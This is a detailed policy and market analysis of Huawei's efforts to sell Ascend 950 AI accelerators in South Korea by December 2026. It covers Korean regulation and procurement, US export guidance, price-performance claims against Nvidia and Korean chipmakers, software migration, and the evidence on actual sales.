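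The National Assembly's annual audit in October 2026 gave lawmakers an obvious opportunity to raise the question. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[종합] PHP 취약점부터 5G·AIDC까지⋯과방위, ICT 현안 집중 점검* covered the science committee's final session on 23 October, and the same reporters covered its session on 6 October. Neither account mentions Huawei's chips. Lawmakers questioned LG Uplus's chief executive about an alleged attempt to conceal a hack, and discussed tax breaks for AI data centres and the government's programme to develop Korean AI models.

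Chinese technology did come up, as a matter of industrial competition. On 6 October Lee Jeong-heon, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, had two Chinese humanoid robots walk into the hearing room to show how far China had advanced. In response, Bae promised to make South Korea's own robotics industry more competitive, according to 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 국감장에 등장한 中 휴머노이드…배경훈 "피지컬AI 생태계 경쟁력 만들 것*. News reports on long hearings leave out many exchanges, and the foreign affairs, industry and intelligence committees held their own audits. The reports therefore show only that Ascend was not a prominent issue in the committee most likely to discuss it.

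In February 2025 the South Korean government blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government devices because officials were concerned about how the company collected user data (Lim, 2025, *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek*). DeepSeek's online service sent users' data to China, whereas an Ascend server in a Korean data centre can process data without sending it abroad. The same reasoning would therefore apply to Ascend only if Huawei had remote access to the server, for instance to maintain it.

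In November 2026 South Korea was among nine allies that signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to 송 (2026), in *美, 韓·日 등 9개 동맹국과 中 견제할 AI 공급망 보호 협정 체결*, the declaration's main purpose is to protect AI technology and the industries behind it from hostile actors who might steal or illegally transfer the technology. Neither this aim nor the similar passage in the Technology Prosperity Deal covers the import of a Chinese chip.

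A company can normally import a server into South Korea without the government's approval, apart from routine checks such as those for electrical interference. If the government says nothing, it has not approved the sale, but the sale can still go ahead under Korean law.

Seoul's answer on phone networks, that private companies should decide, would be less helpful to a buyer of AI chips. In 2013 the US feared espionage, and the two governments could reduce that danger by separating networks. The American legal claim against Ascend chips concerns how Huawei had them made, so a Korean operator could disconnect a SuperPod from every military and government network and still face it. Companies would face a legal risk that LG Uplus did not have when it chose Huawei in 2013 or 2018. The US did not put Huawei on the Entity List until 2019, so LG Uplus had no US warning that using the equipment might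 be illegal.

### Huawei at AI Festa

The government did give Huawei a place at AI Festa, an official public AI event of the science ministry, held at the Coex convention centre in Seoul from 6 to 8 October 2026. Huawei Korea exhibited there, and the conference programme included Brandon Wu's talk on the SuperPod. The event opened on the day Bae answered questions about Chinese robots at the National Assembly.

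The conference slot does not imply approval of Ascend chips. About 350 companies and institutions exhibited, and the roughly 100 speakers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM and Perplexity, according to 장 (2026), in *글로벌 빅테크·국가대표 AI 총출동…6만 8000명 찾은 AI 페스타, K-AI 존재감 높였다*. A conference slot requires no security review of the speaker's products, and the ministry did not announce that it would buy or recommend them.

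The invitation nonetheless suggests that the ministry treats Huawei as an ordinary foreign technology company in commercial settings, much as it did in 2013. Officials who wanted to discourage Korean companies from dealing with Huawei could have kept it off the programme, particularly as the organisers also arranged meetings between suppliers and companies looking for AI products.

### Cloud certification and security reviews

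If the government wanted to restrict Ascend systems, it could start with the computing systems it uses itself. Cloud companies generally need a certificate under the Korea Internet & Security Agency's Cloud Security Assurance Program to serve Korean public bodies. The programme's requirements depend on how sensitive the data is, and it has required providers to keep public-sector systems and data in South Korea.

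That rule would exclude the Ascend service that Huawei Cloud offers from abroad, because Huawei lists no Korean cloud region. A Korean cloud company with Ascend servers in Seoul might still qualify. The certificate covers the whole service, including access controls, encryption and the separation of customers, and no published rule appears to bar accelerators from a particular country. Foreign-owned providers can also qualify, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon had all obtained certificates at the lowest level by 2025.

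The National Intelligence Service is a more likely obstacle. It reviews the security of public bodies' computing projects and checks certain products, including some network equipment, before they go into use. A SuperPod contains a large internal network as well as chips, so the service would have several reasons to examine it. It could advise a ministry against the purchase without publishing a rule or naming Huawei. Public bodies would therefore probably be unable to get an Ascend system, although private companies would remain free to buy one.

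A check before installation also has limits. *보안 취약점 신고·조치·공개 제도(CVD/VDP) 도입 로드맵* (2026), a plan from the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), criticises South Korea's security system for relying on one-off, static inspections. Reported intrusions rose from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, according to the plan. An AI cluster keeps receiving software updates after installation, so one that passed inspection could later become less secure. This is true of Nvidia's systems too, but Korean officials are more likely to worry about updates from a Chinese company.

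### Public procurement

A ministry could also exclude Huawei through the terms of a tender, for example by requiring compatibility with Nvidia's CUDA software or a supplier with no links to countries of concern. South Korea is freer to exclude Chinese companies this way than American or European ones, because China has not joined the World Trade Organization's agreement that opens government contracts to foreign bidders.

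Korean public buyers have not consistently kept out Chinese hardware. State-owned power companies recently bought equipment to detect hidden wireless devices in Chinese solar inverters, which convert a solar panel's current for the grid. 주문정 (2026), in *태양광 인버터 中 무선백도어 막는데 중국산 탐지장비 쓴다?*, reported that some of the detectors themselves contained Chinese communication modules. About 16 per cent of the army's video-conferencing equipment also came from a Chinese manufacturer, according to Kim (2026), in *‘China phobia’ spreads from Huawei to the military*.

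These cases involved small devices and components that a purchasing officer could easily overlook, unlike a Huawei AI cluster worth billions of won. An officer would be more likely to miss an Ascend chip if a Korean company installed it in a server under its own brand, or used it to run a service that a ministry bought by subscription. The local brand name that Huawei was reportedly considering could make the chips harder to notice. To exclude them effectively, Seoul would have to make suppliers disclose the chips behind their services as well as those they deliver.

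### State computing programmes

The government is itself a large buyer of AI computing. Bae told lawmakers in October 2025 that the government would secure 200,000 GPUs within five years, according to Financial News' *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon* (2025). In February 2026, the industry ministry promised more support for Korean AI chips, according to MLex's *South Korea promises stronger support for domestic AI semiconductor development* (2026).

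Both kinds of programme can exclude Huawei without banning it. A tender for a named Nvidia model rules out every other chip, and a subsidy for Korean designs rules out all foreign ones. Huawei could compete only if a programme required a given amount of computing power and accepted any accelerator that provided it. The operator would still have to meet the security requirements and consider the American guidance, which applies to state-funded and private data centres alike.

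The government could use tax policy to influence private buyers too, by making tax benefits conditional on using approved suppliers. It wants 550 trillion won of private investment and 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2029. AI data centres qualify for tax benefits as a national strategic technology, unless they lease out their capacity. Bae promised in October 2026 to discuss extending the benefits to those that do. Bae did not mention any condition on suppliers, so a company that built an eligible centre with Ascend chips could presumably claim the same relief as one that used Nvidia's.

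### The Foreign Trade Act

South Korea's own export controls would do little to stop Huawei. The Foreign Trade Act requires licences for sending strategic goods and technology out of the country, whereas Huawei wants to bring chips in. The act does not make it illegal under Korean law to violate US export law, and it contains no general ban on using a product because its manufacturer broke another country's rules.

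Under the act, a Korean company might still need a licence to supply Huawei with controlled equipment or to send an advanced chip on to a third country. The minister responsible for trade also has emergency powers to restrict imports as well as exports, for reasons that include war and international security obligations. Using these powers against one company's AI chips would be drastic, and China would almost certainly treat it as hostile.

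Seoul could take a milder step. The Japanese government reportedly sent companies working on reconstruction in Ukraine guidelines that warned of the security risks of Huawei equipment. A similar notice to Korean data-centre operators would need no new law. But it would require the government to take a public position on a decision that each company now makes alone, and Seoul has so far avoided doing so.

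### Dependence on the United States and China

South Korea relies on American forces to deter North Korea, which gives Washington influence it lacks in most countries where Huawei sells. But this dependence does not directly determine commercial decisions. In 2014, for example, the US accepted separate networks and did not make the alliance conditional on LG Uplus removing Huawei equipment. Washington would have a stronger security argument against an Ascend system that processed military or intelligence data than against one that ran a shopping company's chatbot.

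The semiconductor industry gives both powers more immediate leverage over Seoul. Samsung and SK Hynix produce about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, and memory accounts for about two-thirds of South Korea's chip exports, according to AMRO (2026), a research organisation that monitors East Asian economies. Memory prices have fallen by 40 to 60 per cent in past downturns, so a trade dispute during a downturn could do unusual damage to the whole economy.

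Samsung and SK Hynix also need American approval to bring US equipment into their Chinese factories, and that approval has become less secure. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Until the end of 2025, both companies had standing authorisations. BIS replaced these with approvals for one year at a time, so the companies need new ones for 2027, just as Huawei is trying to sell its first Ascend systems in South Korea. There is no evidence that Washington has linked the two matters.

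Tariffs also give the US influence over South Korea. In January 2026, the US imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips. The South Korean trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, expected little immediate effect because the first phase excluded the memory chips that Korean companies mainly export, according to LexisNexis' *South Korea says U.S. chip tariff to have limited immediate impact* (2026). Washington could still remove that exemption.

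China can put pressure on the same factories. It regulates their land, power, taxes and workforce, and is a major market for their products. Beijing has punished a Korean company for Seoul's security policy before. After the retail group Lotte provided land for an American missile-defence system in 2017, Chinese authorities closed many of its shops in China, and Lotte eventually sold or shut most of its supermarkets there.

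Beijing has argued that the dispute over Ascend concerns other countries' rights as well as its own. In May 2025 its commerce ministry accused Washington of depriving other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Warns of Legal Action for Enforcing U.S. Ban on Huawei Chips*. China would have much more to object to if South Korea actively joined the American policy by imposing a formal ban than if a Korean company decided to buy from Nvidia.

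Leaving the choice to companies therefore suits the Korean government. If few of them buy Ascend systems, Washington gets most of what it wants and Seoul does not have to ban a Chinese supplier. It works less well for distributors and customers, who have no Korean ban to cite to Huawei and no promise of support if BIS acts against them. The policy would also be hard to maintain if a ministry or a Samsung or SK affiliate bought a SuperPod, because American officials would then probably ask Seoul for its position, as they did over LG Uplus.

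## How Korean buyers weigh Huawei against Nvidia and domestic chips

Since Seoul leaves the decision to companies, each Korean buyer has to judge whether Huawei's chips offer enough value to justify the legal risk. Huawei Korea reportedly plans to argue that the Ascend 950PR has about 2.87 times the inference performance of Nvidia's H20 at about a quarter of the cost. TrendForce took both figures from ETNews. The performance figure appears to be a ratio of theoretical speeds, and published prices do not support the cost figure.

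### The figure of 2.87

Huawei made the performance claim in March 2026, when it launched the Atlas 350, the card with one 950PR chip. Zhang Dixuan, the head of its Ascend computing business, compared the card's 1.56 petaflops of FP4 computing power with Nvidia's H20, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody can verify a comparison in FP4, because the H20 does not support that format.

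The number does match a comparison in FP16, a sixteen-bit format. Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes that draws on Huawei's own documents, gives the Atlas 350 a peak FP16 speed of 425 trillion operations per second. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives 148 trillion for the H20, which makes the ratio 2.87. In FP8 the ratio would be 2.72. Huawei therefore probably divided one data-sheet figure by another rather than timing both chips on the same job. TrendForce reports a gain of up to 60 per cent over the H20 on an actual task, multimodal generation (producing images or video as well as text).

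The H20 is also a weak chip to compare against. Nvidia designed it for China after the US banned sales of faster chips there, and met the limits by cutting its calculation speed while keeping its memory fast. Korean companies can buy Nvidia's full-strength chips. The table below uses Lockwood's figures for Huawei, with the fastest version of the 950DT, and those in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* for Nvidia.

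| | Atlas 350 | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H20 | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, petaflops | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 2.25 |
| FP8, petaflops | 0.80 | 1.03 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Memory speed, TB per second | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.35 | 8.0 |

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, calculates more than twice as fast as the Atlas 350, and the B200 more than five times as fast. According to TrendForce, the 950PR also trails the H200.

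Even against the H20, the Atlas 350 is faster at only one of the two stages of handling a request. It should be about 2.9 times as fast at prefill, which depends on calculation speed, but the H20 is about 2.9 times as fast at decode, which depends on memory speed. At their theoretical speeds, the Atlas 350 would finish a request sooner only if the H20 spent more than about three-quarters of its time on prefill. A service that summarises long contracts in a paragraph might meet that condition, but a chatbot that writes long answers to short questions would not.

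### A quarter, a half or the same price

According to RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a 950PR cost 50,000 to 70,000 yuan in March, or roughly $7,500 to $10,500. Tom's Hardware reported that the complete Atlas 350 card cost 111,000 yuan (about $16,000) and that the H20 cost $15,000 to $25,000 in China, though it warned that AI chips have no real street price. At these prices, the Atlas 350 costs 64 to 107 per cent as much as an H20. The lowest price for the 950PR alone is 30 per cent of the highest H20 price.

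The reported figure of a quarter of the cost may already be adjusted for performance. If an Atlas 350 costs 80 per cent as much as a mid-priced H20 and does 2.87 times the work, each unit of work costs 28 per cent as much. In that case, a salesperson who offers "2.87 times the performance at a quarter of the cost" counts the same advantage twice. ETNews's sources do not explain the calculation, so this is a guess.

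In its separate analysis, ETNews expected Huawei to advertise a price less than half of Nvidia's, but did not name an Nvidia model. This looser figure is more plausible for the 950PR, if compared with one of Nvidia's current chips, but much harder to believe for the 950DT, the chip in the SuperPod. Reuters reported on 10 September 2026 that Huawei had raised the indicated price of a 950DT card to above 250,000 yuan ($37,255), 20 to 50 per cent more than it had quoted two months earlier, because high-bandwidth memory had become so expensive.

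That is more than twice the $16,000 per chip implied by the estimate for DeepSeek's order. At the September price, the chips for a 1,024-chip SuperPod would cost about $38 million. Huawei may give large customers a discount, and it had not published Korean prices, so a Korean buyer could pay anything between the two per-chip prices.

Buyers also need to know which version of the 950DT a quotation covers. Lockwood lists three speed grades and two memory sizes, 144 GB and 96 GB. The SuperPod specification on Huawei's website lists 96 GB per chip and a computing speed that matches the middle grade. A cabinet with those chips has a third less memory than one with the 144 GB version Huawei presented in 2025.

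### A cost example with electricity and migration

A Korean company that wants to run a language model for its customers might compare one SuperPod cabinet with Nvidia's B200. According to Huawei's specification, the cabinet holds 64 Ascend 950DT chips and uses about 100 kilowatts. A B200 reads its memory twice as fast as a 950DT, so 32 B200s match the cabinet's total memory speed. Comparing memory speed favours Huawei, because about 13 B200s would match the cabinet's FP8 calculation speed.

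The example assumes that:

- a B200 costs $40,000 and uses 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server;
- the machines run at full power for four years, cooling adds 30 per cent to their consumption, and electricity costs $0.13 per kilowatt-hour;
- four engineers, each costing $100,000 a year, need six months to move the company's software from CUDA to CANN.

| | 950DT at the September price | 950DT at half of Nvidia's price | Nvidia B200 |
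|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 64 | 64 | 32 |
| Price per chip | $37,255 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Purchase | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | $1.28 million |
| Electricity, four years | $0.59 million | $0.59 million | $0.34 million |
| Software migration | $0.20 million | $0.20 million | None |
| Total | $3.18 million | $2.07 million | $1.62 million |

The middle column shows why a half-price chip may not save money. If the chip also reads memory half as fast, the company has to buy twice as many, which cancels the saving even before electricity and engineers are counted. To match Nvidia's total cost in this example, Huawei would have to sell the 950DT for about $13,000, a third of the assumed price of a B200. At a quarter of the B200's price, the company would save about 12 per cent.

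The result depends heavily on Nvidia's price. If a B200 cost $60,000, Huawei could charge about $23,000 for a 950DT and still match it. The September price would break even only if a B200 cost nearly $89,000.

Migration costs more per chip for small orders because engineers do much the same work for 64 chips as for 1,024. The cost is about $3,100 per chip for one cabinet and about $200 for a full SuperPod. A buyer of a full SuperPod would break even at almost $16,000 per chip, close to the estimated price of DeepSeek's order. The example leaves out the price of external networks. It also makes no allowance for legal risk, which would count only against Huawei.

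Compared with the Nvidia system, electricity adds about $3,900 per Huawei chip over the four years, a noticeable amount but less important than the purchase price. Delivering the power and removing the heat may be a bigger problem. Older data centres often provide 10 kilowatts or less per cabinet, at most a tenth of what Huawei's cabinets need. Nvidia's densest systems have the same problem, which is a reason to choose smaller servers from either company. Even Huawei's small Atlas 350 card uses up to 600 watts, 50% more than an H20.

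### DeepSeek's evidence from live use

The best evidence that the Ascend 950 can run a demanding service comes from DeepSeek. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips and said the chips already handle substantial live traffic. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test because a live service must cope with sudden peaks, faults and requests of very different lengths.

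DeepSeek also published measurements from its live system, which uses the 950DT. *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026) reports a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer, with prompts averaging 98,440 tokens (words or parts of words). Each answer then appeared at 137.9 tokens per second, far above the limit of 28 tokens per second calculated earlier for a model that fills one chip. The speed is higher because DeepSeek's models use only a small part of their parameters for each token and are spread over many chips.

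The wait was short largely because the system had already processed an average of 97.2 per cent of each prompt and stored the results in the KV cache. This happens when a user continues a long conversation or many users send the same instructions. Only about 2,800 tokens per prompt were new. A fully loaded card processes 26,030 new tokens per second, so it would take about a tenth of a second to process those 2,800 and nearly four seconds to process the full prompt. A Korean company whose customers each upload a different document can expect a wait closer to four seconds, unless it divides each prompt among several cards.

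DeepSeek estimated revenue of about 117.9 yuan per card per hour at its off-peak prices. At that rate, a card costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 2,100 hours, or three months, not counting electricity, staff and other costs. Few Korean operators could expect the same return, because the estimate depends on DeepSeek's huge number of users and on charging customers for text that the system has largely processed already.

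DeepSeek has exceptional engineers and close ties to Huawei. Its figures cover only inference on the 950DT, so they do not show how fast the cheaper 950PR is or how well either chip trains a new model. DeepSeek did not publish the same test on Nvidia hardware, so a buyer can conclude that the 950DT works well at scale but not that it is the cheaper choice.

At AI Festa in Seoul in October, a member of Huawei's exhibition staff told a reporter that more than 1,000 SuperPods of several series were in commercial use and that 90 Chinese hospitals used the Atlas 850E server (박, 2026, *슈퍼팟 1천세트 깔았다…화웨이 ‘AI 풀스택’의 힘*). The hospital example is useful for a Korean company that wants a modest inference system. But Lockwood attributes more than 1,000 SuperPods to the older Ascend 910C alone, so the total is evidence of Huawei's experience with large systems rather than of the 950's reliability.

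### Moving programs from CUDA to CANN

The difficulty of switching from Nvidia to Ascend depends on how a company wrote its software. A PyTorch program that uses only standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, may need just a few changed lines, because PyTorch can run those operations through either Nvidia's CUDA or Huawei's CANN. Developers still need to check the results and the speed. Companies that want more performance often write kernels, small programs that control the Nvidia chip directly, and developers have to rewrite or replace those for Ascend.

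Huawei has tried to make that rewriting more familiar. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR Just Won Over Chinese Customers by Mimicking CUDA* explains that the newer CANN Next lets developers write in the style of CUDA, with settings such as the number of threads (parallel strands of work) suited to Huawei's chips. A developer can therefore reuse the idea of a CUDA kernel and much of its structure, but the compiled Nvidia program will not run on an Ascend chip.

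The chip has also become more like a GPU. Lockwood notes that the 950 supports SIMT, the method Nvidia's chips use to run the same instruction in many threads at once, each with its own data. It also fetches memory in 128-byte blocks, down from 512 bytes in the previous generation. A kernel that needs 100 bytes from each of many scattered places would waste 412 bytes per fetch on the older chip and 28 on the new one. CUDA programs often read memory this way, so the change should reduce how much redesign they need.

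Chinese customers seem to have noticed the improvement. According to BNN Bloomberg (2026), private technology companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large numbers, but ByteDance and Alibaba planned to order the 950PR after successful tests. People familiar with the plans cited its better compatibility with CUDA and faster responses. Both companies have large engineering teams and limited access to Nvidia's best chips, so they have more reason to accept the remaining work than a Korean start-up does.

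Moving to Huawei would be easiest for a company that already runs DeepSeek's models. In October DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software behind its own services, which supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). Because the Ascend code was published in December, a Korean operator would not have to write the most difficult kernels itself. Huawei also advertises support for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. A company with an unusual model of its own would benefit less from this code and support.

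DeepInfer would also make it easier to leave Huawei, since the same framework runs on Nvidia hardware. But it reduces only the software part of the dependence on one supplier that ETNews warned about. A customer who buys a whole SuperPod still cannot connect Nvidia chips to its UnifiedBus network or buy spare parts elsewhere. A few Atlas servers running DeepInfer are a safer start for a buyer worried about dependence. Nvidia's customers also depend on their supplier, mainly through CUDA, but they can choose among many server makers and cloud companies.

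### Supply, timing and reputation

The high price and short supply of Nvidia's chips may help Huawei more than the performance of its own chips does. A semiconductor industry source told ETNews that companies fear falling behind in AI if they cannot buy chips quickly. For a start-up that would otherwise wait many months, a slower chip available now could be worth its higher running cost.

But that argument depends on Huawei delivering promptly, and demand in China is strong. The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips before DeepSeek released its V4 model, and that the price of the 950PR had risen 20 per cent in a few weeks. Lockwood, citing Reuters, says that because of this demand, Huawei does not intend to expand abroad "in a fully fledged way".

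Korean buyers also have a reason to wait. According to Lockwood, Huawei has moved up the release of the 950DT's successor, the 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei originally planned for the 960 to have twice the computing power and memory speed of the 950. A company that takes delivery of a 950DT in December 2026 could therefore own an outdated chip within months, although Korean customers may not get the 960DT as soon as it appears in China.

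The effect of Huawei's reputation is harder to estimate. 정 expected the burden of adopting a Chinese product to make it hard for Huawei to establish itself, and Tom's Hardware lists security, heat and lock-in as other likely objections. These doubts come from industry observers, not from named companies that tested an Ascend chip and rejected it. Even a company that already uses other Huawei equipment, such as a bank or hospital, may not want to explain to its customers why their data passes through a Huawei machine, particularly if the saving is small.

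### What Korean companies have bought

The largest Korean companies have made enormous commitments to Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that the Korean government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver would deploy more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Plans grew again at a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, which NVIDIA's *At AI Summit, South Korea Outlines Its AI Future* describes:

| Buyer | Plan announced or extended in July 2026 |
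|---|---|
| Naver | About 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs at its Sejong data centre, with 200 megawatts of power |
| SK Group | A partnership worth more than $500 billion to build AI infrastructure with Vera Rubin systems |
| Hyundai Motor Group | A robotics and vehicle programme that extends a build-out of 50,000 Blackwell GPUs |

These are plans, and Nvidia did not announce how many of the chips it had delivered. The numbers can change quickly. Naver's July plan was more than three times the size of its June plan, and companies can also delay or shrink such projects. The SK figure covers a broad investment partnership, so it is not the value of a chip order.

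Some Nvidia systems are already running. SK Telecom opened its Haein cluster, with more than 1,000 B200s, on 1 August 2025. *SKT's Haein Gains Momentum as a Core Driver of Korea's AI Strategy* (2026) reported six months later that the cluster was running stably and described it as a core system for the government's project to develop Korean AI models. In 2025 the government chose NHN Cloud, Kakao and Naver Cloud to buy and operate about 13,000 Nvidia GPUs for public use. Start-ups and universities that receive computing time from these programmes write their software for CUDA from the beginning, which will make a later move to Huawei less attractive.

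These purchases do not mean that the buyers have rejected Ascend. A company can order Nvidia chips for training and still consider Huawei for cheap inference later, and most of the Nvidia plans do not require the buyer to use one supplier. A company's silence does not show that it has decided either, because many buyers do not discuss suppliers until they sign a contract, and the American guidance gives those interested in Ascend another reason to keep quiet. When an audience member asked Winston Jiang of Huawei Korea on 24 November when the chips would arrive, he answered only that sales were under way, as 방 reported, and did not name a customer.

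The scale of the Nvidia plans suggests that Huawei might find a buyer among companies smaller than Naver. Naver's 100,000 GPUs are as many chips as almost 98 SuperPods of 1,024 chips each, so a single Huawei system would hardly affect its costs, while the legal risk could extend to the whole company. Huawei has more to offer a mid-sized company that needs a few dozen chips, runs an open model and cannot get a good price or early delivery from Nvidia. But such a company also has fewer engineers to carry out a migration and less money to survive a mistake.

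AMD offers such buyers an American alternative to Nvidia without the legal problem of a Chinese chip. KT, South Korea's second-largest mobile operator, worked with Moreh, a Korean software company, to build a cluster of about 1,200 AMD MI250 accelerators, on which Moreh trained a Korean language model with 221 billion parameters. The project shows that a large Korean company will use hardware without CUDA if a local partner does much of the software work. Huawei's distributors would have to provide similar help. ZDNet Korea reported in October 2026 that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was widening the company's cooperation with South Korea's AI industry.

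### Rebellions and FuriosaAI

South Korea also has its own accelerator makers, the best known being Rebellions and FuriosaAI. Both focus on inference, where Huawei's price argument is strongest. Rebellions says its Rebel-Quad chip reaches 2 petaflops in FP8 and has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB per second. On paper, it calculates about twice as fast as a 950DT and has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth. Samsung manufactures the chip.

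FuriosaAI's RNGD is smaller and uses much less power, about 180 watts. LG AI Research tested the chip with its Exaone language model, measured 2.25 times as much inference performance per watt as with GPUs, and announced in July 2025 that it would adopt the chip. LG's test is more useful to a Korean buyer than Huawei's figure of 2.87 because a named customer ran a real model. However, better performance per watt does not mean that each chip is faster or that the whole system is cheaper.

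The state has supported these companies for years. Its K-Cloud project, which it announced in 2022 with a planned budget of about 826 billion won up to 2030, pays for the development of Korean accelerators and for data centres that test them. Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and KT Cloud took part in the first stage. The government also made AI chips a target of its 150 trillion won National Growth Fund. This support lowers the buyer's risk because a public programme can pay for the first installation and the engineers who adapt the software. Huawei would have to cover those costs itself or pass them on to the customer.

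Large Korean companies also have a financial interest in domestic chips. KT and SK Telecom became shareholders in Rebellions, SK Telecom through the 2024 merger of its chip affiliate, Sapeon, with Rebellions. Samsung makes Rebellions' processor, and SK Hynix supplies memory to FuriosaAI. If any of these companies wanted a second supplier alongside Nvidia, it would have good reason to try a Korean one before Huawei.

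Tom's Hardware, citing ETNews, describes Huawei's arrival as a competitive threat to Korean accelerator companies because Huawei has a larger supply and more mature software. This assessment comes from the press, not from Rebellions or FuriosaAI. Huawei does threaten their sales to customers who want a complete cluster, since it already sells one and DeepSeek has proved Huawei's chips under heavy use. The Korean companies have yet to show that they can supply and support systems on that scale.

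Korean chip companies are in a much better legal position than Huawei, because the BIS guidance does not apply to chips that Samsung makes for them in South Korea. They can also support customers in Korean and compete for public contracts where Huawei is likely to be absent. If Huawei charges close to its September price for the 950DT, they may not have to undercut it by much.

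## What had been sold and installed by December 2026

A search of Korean-language news on 6 December 2026 found no signed contract, trial, named customer or running installation of Ascend 950 chips in South Korea. Huawei Korea was offering the chips and reportedly aimed to launch them in the fourth quarter, which had more than three weeks left. The search was short and did not cover customs records or the English-language press, so it could have missed a small or unpublicised sale.

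### "Sales under way"

Huawei Korea's latest known statement on the subject came on 24 November 2026, after Winston Jiang spoke about AI agents at a breakfast meeting of Korean chief information officers in Seoul. An audience member asked when Huawei's Ascend chips would come to Korea. Jiang answered "세일즈중", roughly "sales under way", 방 reported.

Jiang did not correct the question's premise that the chips had not yet arrived, and gave no date. "Sales" can mean anything from a first meeting to final price negotiations. After that, a SuperPod buyer would still have to sign a contract, wait for delivery, prepare the power and cooling, and get the machine running. Jiang's answer is consistent with Huawei having several customers close to signing or none.

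Jiang also had good reason to name an Ascend customer if he could, because the people in the room choose their companies' computing equipment and he had just told them that LG, Samsung and Kakao use other Huawei products. A confidential Ascend contract is still possible.

Huawei's public account had changed little over the year. In December 2025 the company was discussing supplying Ascend 950 clusters to some Korean firms, according to 남궁. In October 2026 Brandon Wu, its technology chief for Asia-Pacific, said at AI Festa that he hoped for closer technical exchange and cooperation with Korean customers and partners, as 박 reported. Neither report names a Korean company that had ordered a system.

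### What the evidence supports, by strength

| Kind of evidence | Found by 6 December 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's confirmation | None | Nothing |
| Distributor's statement | None about Ascend chips | Nothing |
| Huawei's own statements | Talks with Korean firms (December 2025), sales under way (November 2026) | An active sales effort |
| Unnamed industry sources | Two distributors under contract, fourth-quarter launch target (July 2026) | Preparations for selling |

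Confirmation from a customer would be the best evidence, because the customer knows whether the machine works and, given the American guidance, has little to gain from exaggerating. A distributor would know about orders but would benefit from appearing successful. The July details came from unnamed sources who spoke to 정, and Tom's Hardware only repeated them.

Hansol PNS, one of the two reported distributors, has spoken publicly about Huawei only in connection with other products. Its distribution contract, signed on 10 February 2023, covers storage and network equipment, according to 변 (2023), in *한솔PNS IT서비스부문, 한국화웨이와 총판 계약 체결*. That was almost three years before Huawei Korea announced its AI chips. Kim Hyung-joon, who headed Hansol PNS, praised Huawei's ability to supply good-value equipment reliably while supply chains were very uncertain. The contract makes Hansol PNS a plausible distributor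 for Ascend systems but is not evidence that it has sold any.

Customs data would probably not show whether Ascend servers had been imported, because South Korea publishes import statistics by type of goods and country of origin, not by brand. An Ascend server would be counted with other Chinese computers. The National Radio Research Agency's public register may be more useful, because it lists equipment by model once the supplier has met South Korea's rules on electromagnetic interference. A listing for an Atlas server would show that Huawei or a distributor was ready to sell it, but not that anyone had bought it.

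Huawei would find it difficult to install a large system in Korea unnoticed. A SuperPod with 1,024 chips fills 16 liquid-cooled computing cabinets, which together use about 1.6 megawatts. Electricians, cooling contractors and rival suppliers would soon hear about a project of that size. An eight-chip server, or a few Atlas 350 cards in a company's existing machines, could run for months without attracting attention. The lack of news is therefore reasonable evidence against a large installation but weak evidence against a small trial.

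Korean reports mention only one Ascend machine in South Korea. Huawei showed an Atlas 850E server on its stand at AI Festa in October, according to 박, who did not say whether it was running. Companies often take equipment home after a trade fair, so the exhibit is not evidence of a sale.

### Storage, batteries and base stations

Huawei already has large Korean customers, but they do not necessarily use its AI chips. The storage at LG and Samsung, the power products at Kakao and the 5G base stations in Seoul that Jiang described all work without Ascend chips. A company can use Huawei storage and batteries in a data centre whose accelerators all come from Nvidia.

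방 reports that Huawei Korea supplies major Korean companies with "computing" products as well as storage, but "computing" is ambiguous. At Huawei, the category includes both Ascend systems and ordinary servers with the company's general-purpose Kunpeng processors. Jiang did not name a computing customer or say that any of these products contained Ascend chips. The question about when Ascend would arrive would also have made little sense if he had just told the audience that Korean companies were using it.

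Huawei has an advantage in selling Ascend to these customers, because their purchasing departments have already approved it as a supplier and their engineers know some of its equipment. But the American guidance on advanced chips does not apply to storage systems or batteries, so a company that bought those may still refuse an Ascend server on legal advice.

Huawei Korea is fairly small. Jiang put its workforce at about 220 people, 84 per cent of them hired locally, in two offices in Seoul and one in Busan. They also handle the mobile networks, storage and power products. They could probably support one or two large AI clusters with help from China. For dozens of small installations, Huawei would need its distributors' engineers, which may be why it had reportedly begun technical training by July.

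### The figure of more than 1,000 SuperPods

Huawei's staff at AI Festa gave 박 a figure of more than 1,000 SuperPods, but this covers several product series, so the number of Ascend 950 systems is smaller. Nobody at the stand claimed that any of these were in Korea.

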